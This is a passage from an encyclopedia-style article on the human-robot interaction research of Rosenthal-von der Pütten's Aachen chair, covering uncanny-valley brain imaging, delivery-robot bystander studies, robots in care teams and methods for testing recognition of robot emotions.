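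When the researchers multiplied the activity measured in the two regions, the result resembled the pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This is limited support, because many formulas could reproduce a pattern of six averages. The result of multiplication also depends on where each signal's zero lies, and fMRI signals have no natural zero. The study also found no direct coupling between the temporoparietal junction and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so the temporoparietal signal would have to travel through another region. Scans of this kind cannot establish that one region's activity causes another's.

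Grabenhorst said the team was surprised to see the ventromedial prefrontal cortex respond just as the hypothesis predicts. But this region tracks how much people like many kinds of things, and the participants liked the artificial humans less than the linear trend predicted. One would expect roughly this dip in activity whatever the reason for the dislike. The evidence is thinner for the more distinctive claim about how the dip arises.

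Participants with deeper valleys in their ratings also tended to have deeper valleys in ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity (*r* = 0.58). With 21 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. When the valley in the ratings was calculated another way, the correlation fell to 0.41 and was no longer significant. The authors called the relationship exploratory.

During the choices, activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion, was higher when the two figures were closer in value. People who showed this relationship more strongly accepted fewer gifts from androids and artificial humans. The press release called this a "rejection signal". However, the same relationship appeared when the choice involved humans, so it was not specific to uncanny machines.

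### Does it contradict the 2014 survey?

In 2014 Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer found that a straight line or a quadratic curve described ratings of 40 robots better than the cubic curve that Mori's drawing implies. The 2019 paper reports that likability was "well described" by a cubic curve, which accounted for 57 per cent of the variation across all the pictures. It does not compare the cubic with simpler curves, as the 2014 study did.

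The two results are compatible because the studies covered different ranges of human likeness. The 2014 survey included only robots, so it could not show liking recover at the human end of the scale, and few if any of its robots looked as human as the later study's artificial humans. The later study covered that near-human range and found the clearest dip there. Differences between the robots themselves are an unlikely explanation, because the later study took most of its less human-like robots from the 2014 survey.

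Androids also fell below the line in 2019, though less far. This need not conflict with the 2014 finding that people liked androids more than some humanoid robots. *D* measures how far liking falls below a straight line. A figure can fall below that line and still be liked more than a less human-like one. Mori's valley requires liking to drop as figures become more human-like. The artificial humans met this stricter condition, since participants liked them less than the androids.

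It is doubtful whether the dip has much to do with robots. The figures that produced it were altered photographs of people, with grey skin and mismatched proportions, and participants may have disliked them because they looked ill or badly edited. The authors also suggested that the androids may have had a weaker effect because participants had already seen the artificial humans and found the androids less strange by comparison. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, found that liking rose with human likeness among robots in the low to medium range, but researchers had tested too few very human-like robots to tell whether it then drops.

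Still pictures are a further limitation, since the people interviewed for the 2015 paper had stressed movement and social context. Each class also had only six pictures, so one or two unusually unpleasant images could have a large influence. Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) also used still images in *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*. They recorded the brain's electrical responses and found no convincing differences between real faces and either androids or people in lifelike silicone masks. This gives the 2019 result no independent support, but does not refute it, because such recordings are poor at isolating activity in a region like the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

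In the press release, Rosenthal-von der Pütten described the work as the first to show individual differences in the strength of the uncanny valley. MacDorman and Entezari had reported differences in sensitivity four years earlier, and *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals' Need for Structure* (2017) also examined who has a deeper valley. Her claim is easier to defend if it refers to differences in the brain as well as in ratings. She concluded that "there is no one robot design that fits—or scares—all users" and that smart behaviour matters greatly, because people will abandon robots that aren't useful.

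### Cooperation with a virtual agent

An experiment from the year before the brain study used the prisoner's dilemma to test how an agent's behaviour affects people. The brain study did not test this, since its figures never did anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. If only one betrays, that suspect goes free and the other serves the maximum sentence. If both betray, both serve a fairly long sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray, so staying silent counts as cooperation.

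In *With or against Each Other?* (2018), Straßmann, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer had 80 students and older people play a game against a virtual agent controlled by a hidden experimenter. The agent used cooperative body language with some participants but not with others. Its body language did not affect how often people cooperated or how cooperative they thought the agent was. The agent's decisions in the game did affect their willingness to cooperate, and the older participants cooperated more often than the students.

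The researchers concluded that the body language had been too subtle. If so, more obvious gestures might still work. The effect of the agent's decisions is also less social than it might seem, because a player who wants a good result has reason to watch an opponent's moves even if the opponent is a program with no face.

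## Research at the Aachen chair, 2019 to 2026

At Aachen, Rosenthal-von der Pütten has increasingly studied robots that people meet in public places or at work. Her chair's offices are on Theaterplatz. RWTH Aachen's staff directory lists a FabLab (a workshop for building prototypes) and a large laboratory for human-robot interaction among the chair's facilities.

Several of the chair's researchers have repeatedly co-written papers with her. Anna Abrams works on groups that include robots. Heqiu Song, a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate in child-robot interaction from Eindhoven University of Technology, is first author on the recent studies of delivery robots. Stefan Schiffer wrote *BUSSARD* (2023) with Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Bastian Leibe. The paper is about helping robots understand social situations so that they can make decisions on their own.

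In 2025 the chair described its work in a chapter of *Creating Communication and Media Research Labs: A Blueprint for Success*. According to dblp, the book's three editors had already written two conference papers with Rosenthal-von der Pütten, in 2019 and 2021, on links between communication research and human-robot interaction. The chair also studies topics other than robots, and RWTH Aachen's list of its publications includes a 2025 paper on how social influences affect teenagers' privacy decisions.

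### Robots and bystanders

Most people who meet a delivery robot are not its customers. In 2020 Rosenthal-von der Pütten, David Sirkin, Abrams and Laura Platte called these bystanders "the forgotten" of their field in the title of a two-page conference paper. Bystanders who dislike a robot still have to share the pavement with it and can't choose another service as a customer could.

In *No Need for Speed?* (2025), Song, Preuschoff and colleagues, with Rosenthal-von der Pütten as last author, studied how early a robot should signal which way it will go. Earlier experiments had tested speeds only up to 3.6 km/h, which is slower than people walk and would make deliveries inefficient. The team tested seven speeds from 1 to 7 miles per hour (1.6 to 11.3 km/h).

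In the first experiment, 74 people watched videos of a robot driving towards them along a corridor 2.1 metres wide. The person holding the camera walked towards the robot at a steady pace, so viewers saw roughly what a pedestrian would see. They pressed a button when they would change course to avoid a collision, then rated how comfortable and safe the robot made them feel.

Before watching the videos, 26 of these people had taken part in a second experiment, which used a real robot. They stood in a university corridor beside an open door while the robot drove at them 14 times, and stepped through the door when it came uncomfortably close. The paper's abstract gives only 48 and 11 participants for the two experiments, perhaps because it describes an earlier stage of the work.

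The table shows the average results for four of the seven speeds. The time left is the corridor distance divided by the robot's speed, and the safety ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Robot's speed | Distance in videos | Distance in corridor | Time left in corridor | Safety rating in corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mph | 5.05 m | 1.48 m | 3.3 s | 6.3 |
| 3 mph | 6.38 m | 2.40 m | 1.8 s | 5.1 |
| 5 mph | 8.07 m | 3.36 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 |
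| 7 mph | 9.12 m | 4.56 m | 1.5 s | 2.6 |

People wanted more distance from faster robots and felt less safe and less comfortable with them. The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of distances. If *v* is the robot's speed in miles per hour and *d* the distance in metres, the lines are

*d* = 4.34 + 0.65*v* (videos)

*d* = 0.93 + 0.53*v* (corridor)

One mile per hour is about 0.45 metres per second, so the corridor formula gives a fixed gap of just under a metre plus the distance the robot covers in 1.2 seconds.

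Song and colleagues argue that passers-by should ideally have about the same time to react at every speed. But a robot that signalled at the distance given by their formula would leave people the least time at the highest speeds, when they feel least safe. The formula also describes an average, so roughly half of passers-by would want more room. People would need to notice and understand the signal before the robot got that close, because the formula gives the distance at which they moved. The researchers therefore treat the result as a minimum.

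The distances in the videos were more than three metres longer than those in the corridor, partly because the camera was moving, which brought viewer and robot together faster. But at 7 mph viewers still left themselves about 2.3 seconds before a collision, compared with 1.5 seconds in the corridor. The tasks also differed, since viewers chose the right moment to change course, while people in the corridor waited until they no longer wanted to stay. The corridor formula applies to someone who is standing still, knows a robot is coming and has an exit nearby. It probably gives too short a distance for somebody walking with a phone, and the researchers want to study inattentive pedestrians next.

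Participants' favourite speed was 3.6 mph on average, slightly faster than a normal walk, although they had felt safest at the two lowest speeds. Some found a very slow robot weird or thought it had a fault. Pet owners and people with experience of robots did not let the robot come any closer than others did, contrary to an earlier study by Takayama and Pantofaru. However, many participants studied at a technical university, and an effect of experience is hard to detect in a group so used to technology.

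The robot in these experiments gave no signals, but other work at the chair examines which signals might be useful. Pedestrians often show where they are heading by looking there, and Carla Jakobowsky, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten studied such cues from humans and robots in *Gaze-Cues of Humans and Robots on Pedestrian Ways* (2024). In *Follow Me* (2024), Pia Dautzenberg, Stefan Ladwig and Rosenthal-von der Pütten reported that a robot's human-like appearance and communication affect how people judge it and how they move along with it. In a 2021 paper with Gudrun Voß, the same three researchers had reported positive effects of human-like communication by a delivery robot.

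Some bystanders attack robots, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten continued to study how other people respond. In the Pleo experiments, viewers had felt sorry for a robot that cried out when somebody hurt it. Anna Rothermel, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten reported in *Feel for me!* (2023) that a robot's reactions to abuse influence people's empathy. Song and Rosenthal-von der Pütten's *Can you let me go?* (2024) examines what a delivery robot says when someone physically bullies it and how this affects other people present.

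They measured perceived safety, comfort, the acceptability of the robot and "existence acceptance", which appears to mean accepting that the robot is there. Separating these outcomes makes sense because a pleading robot might win sympathy and still make onlookers uneasy. Existence acceptance also suits bystanders better than the usual measure, which is whether people intend to use a technology. In 2021, Abrams, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and three colleagues had examined how well existing models of technology acceptance fit delivery robots.

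People can also hinder a robot without attacking it. Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), again with Rosenthal-von der Pütten as last author, approached this problem from the bystander's perspective in *Exploring Participatory Design for Delivery Robots to Prevent and Address Impediment*. Participatory design involves the people a technology will affect in designing it, which for delivery robots has to include people who did not ask for them.

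### Groups and teams

A 2024 conference paper in the chair's publication list examines how a group's composition and a visible token of membership may influence whether outsiders see people and robots as one group.

In a 2020 paper, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Abrams also considered what might happen to relations inside such groups if a robot that learns from its users adapts better to some members than to others. The robot might, for example, learn to understand the person who talks to it most and keep misunderstanding everybody else. In 2023 Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Schiffer proposed ways to detect this kind of unfairness and restore good relations in the group.

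For *Teaming up with robots* (2025), Abrams, Plum and Rosenthal-von der Pütten interviewed 14 healthcare workers from local hospitals and care homes to find out whether people would accept a robot into a team at all. Nine of them worked directly with patients, four sterilised instruments and one worked in quality management. Only one had used a robot at work, a surgical system. The interviewers asked participants to imagine a robotic assistant in their workplace, instead of starting from a particular machine.

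All of them thought a robot could fetch and carry things, but they disagreed about how much more it should do. Some expected robots to take over more and more tasks, eventually including the care of patients. Others wanted to keep washing patients themselves, partly because a nurse who washes a patient also checks the skin and notices how the person moves and behaves.

Participants also disagreed about whether a robot could be a team member. Arguments in favour concerned work, such as shared tasks and common goals, while those against were mostly social, such as that a robot can't join a coffee break, come to the Christmas dinner or laugh at a story. One participant wanted the robot to wear the ward's uniform "because he belongs to the team". Another thought that even a name would make no difference: "we can call the device Paul, but it's still the device Paul."

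Nobody imagined a robot in charge, and most ranked it below every human colleague. One nurse also ranked it below a ventilator, because without a ventilator somebody would have to help the patient breathe by hand.

Two participants expected a robot to bring the team closer together, but for opposite reasons. One thought everybody would unite out of fear for their jobs, while the other compared the robot to a puppy that the whole family looks after. A questionnaire that asked only about team spirit would have missed this difference, which is a good argument for interviews at this stage.

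Abrams and colleagues draw on these answers to criticize how researchers define teams. Standard definitions mention common goals, interdependent work and mutual accountability, but leave out sociability and empathy because everyone takes these for granted in people. These unstated requirements start to matter when a robot might join the team. Abrams and colleagues therefore offer one definition for all-human teams and another for human teams that use robots as tools. They decline to define a mixed team until researchers know which human qualities it requires.

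The weak point in this argument is that it treats the qualities of a good team as requirements for belonging to any team. A human colleague who never comes for coffee is still a member of the team. The interviewers also asked what makes a good team before they asked whether a robot could belong to a team, which may have led people to think of trust and a pleasant atmosphere. The authors acknowledge this problem when they ask whether a robot that does its job perfectly might count as a member of a team that is not a good one.

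In earlier articles, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Marc Hassenzahl and other researchers used the word "otherware" for autonomous systems that people deal with as counterparts. They argued in the title of a 2020 paper that such systems need "otherness". This view suggests a different approach, in which a robot might find a place among colleagues without imitating them.

The healthcare workers were more optimistic than Abrams and colleagues had expected from earlier research. They wonder whether some of this was *Zweckoptimismus*, German for optimism that people adopt because it serves a purpose. One participant said that nobody would even think of using robots if there were enough staff. Abrams and colleagues also conclude that their sample contained few harsh opponents because few exist. But 14 volunteers recruited with the help of staff superiors cannot support that conclusion, because employees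 who strongly object to robots may well ignore such an invitation.

### How the question changes the answer

Rosenthal-von der Pütten has also worked on the methods of her field. In 2021 she and Abrams contributed a long chapter on empirical methods to a handbook on socially interactive agents. In 2025 she published a large test of a method that robot designers often use, in which they show people a robot's expression and count how many recognise the intended emotion.

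In *Within, Between, Forced Choice, or Likert Scale*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Arndt and colleagues (2025) examined how much the result depends on how researchers ask the question. In two online experiments, they showed people pictures of a computer-generated human face or one of three robots, iCat, Flobi and Kobian-RIII. Each face was either neutral or expressed anger, fear, surprise, sadness or happiness. In one experiment, 2,654 people each saw a single picture. In the other, 419 people each saw all six expressions of the same face.

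Participants answered in one of four formats. In forced choice, they had to pick one of six labels, with no "none of these" option. On the rating scale, they rated how well each label fitted, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). In the other two formats, they answered in their own words and had either to name the emotion in the picture or only to describe the picture.

Because ratings are not right or wrong by themselves, the researchers counted an emotion as recognised if its label received a rating of at least 4 and every other label received a lower one. Suppose, for example, that ten people look at a robot meant to appear afraid, and only the labels "fear" and "surprise" seem at all suitable to them.

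| Number of people | Rating for fear | Rating for surprise | Forced choice | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | all pick fear | recognised |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | two pick fear, one surprise | not recognised (tie) |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | both pick fear | not recognised (too low) |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | both pick surprise | not recognised |

Seven out of ten people recognise the fear with forced choice and three do with the rating scale, although all ten see the same thing in both cases. The two people in the third row don't really think the robot looks afraid, but with forced choice they have to pick a label, and fear is the closest.

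The real experiments also produced large differences. These are the percentages of correct answers across all faces and expressions:

| Answer format | One picture per person | Six pictures per person |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 63.7 | 75.3 |
| Rating scale | 48.3 | 65.2 |
| Naming the emotion freely | 50.2 | 58.7 |
| Describing the picture freely | 30.1 | 57.3 |

Some of the advantage of forced choice comes from guessing. A person who picks one of six labels at random will be right about 17 per cent of the time, while a random word typed in a text box will almost never be right. If everyone who failed to recognise an expression had guessed at random, true recognition under forced choice would be about 56 per cent in the first experiment, and its lead over free naming would shrink from 13.5 percentage points to about six. When people saw only one picture, however, 62.9 per cent named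 happiness without a list, compared with 54.6 per cent who identified it from one.

The figure for free descriptions is low, but people may have seen the emotion without mentioning it, since "a robot" is also a correct answer to the question. Only 10.7 per cent of people mentioned happiness when describing a single happy face, compared with 67.3 per cent when describing six faces in a row. After a few faces, participants could presumably tell that the study was about emotions.

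Seeing several faces also helps people eliminate answers. If they have called one face angry, they are less likely to use that label again. Recognition was 16.6 percentage points higher overall when participants saw six pictures. However, the team ran the two experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them. It had to drop its attention checks in the first experiment and kept 97 per cent of participants. In the second, it used new checks and kept 77 per cent, so some of the difference may reflect more careful participants.

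The main warning holds despite this, because the team compared the answer formats within each experiment. Most studies of robots' emotional expressions use forced choice and show each person several expressions. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues conclude that these studies may exaggerate how well people recognize the expressions. They recommend showing each participant one expression, or running both kinds of experiment and comparing the results. Researchers who use rating scales should decide in advance what counts as recognition, and those who use forced choice should at least add an option such as "none of the above". The team did not test how much that option would help.

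They also warn designers not to assume that every user will recognise an expression in every situation. A smile can show happiness, politeness or embarrassment, and a viewer can't tell which from a picture of the face alone.

### Standing in the field

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Barbara Bruno of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology were the publication chairs of RO-MAN 2025. RO-MAN is an annual conference on communication between robots and people, and its 34th meeting took place in Eindhoven in August 2025. Rosenthal-von der Pütten had published in its proceedings since at least 2017, and the participatory design study appeared in the 2025 volume.

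The chair's publications from the same year include "Human–Robot Interaction: Successes, Hurdles, and Remaining Challenges", a six-page article in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* on the state of the field.
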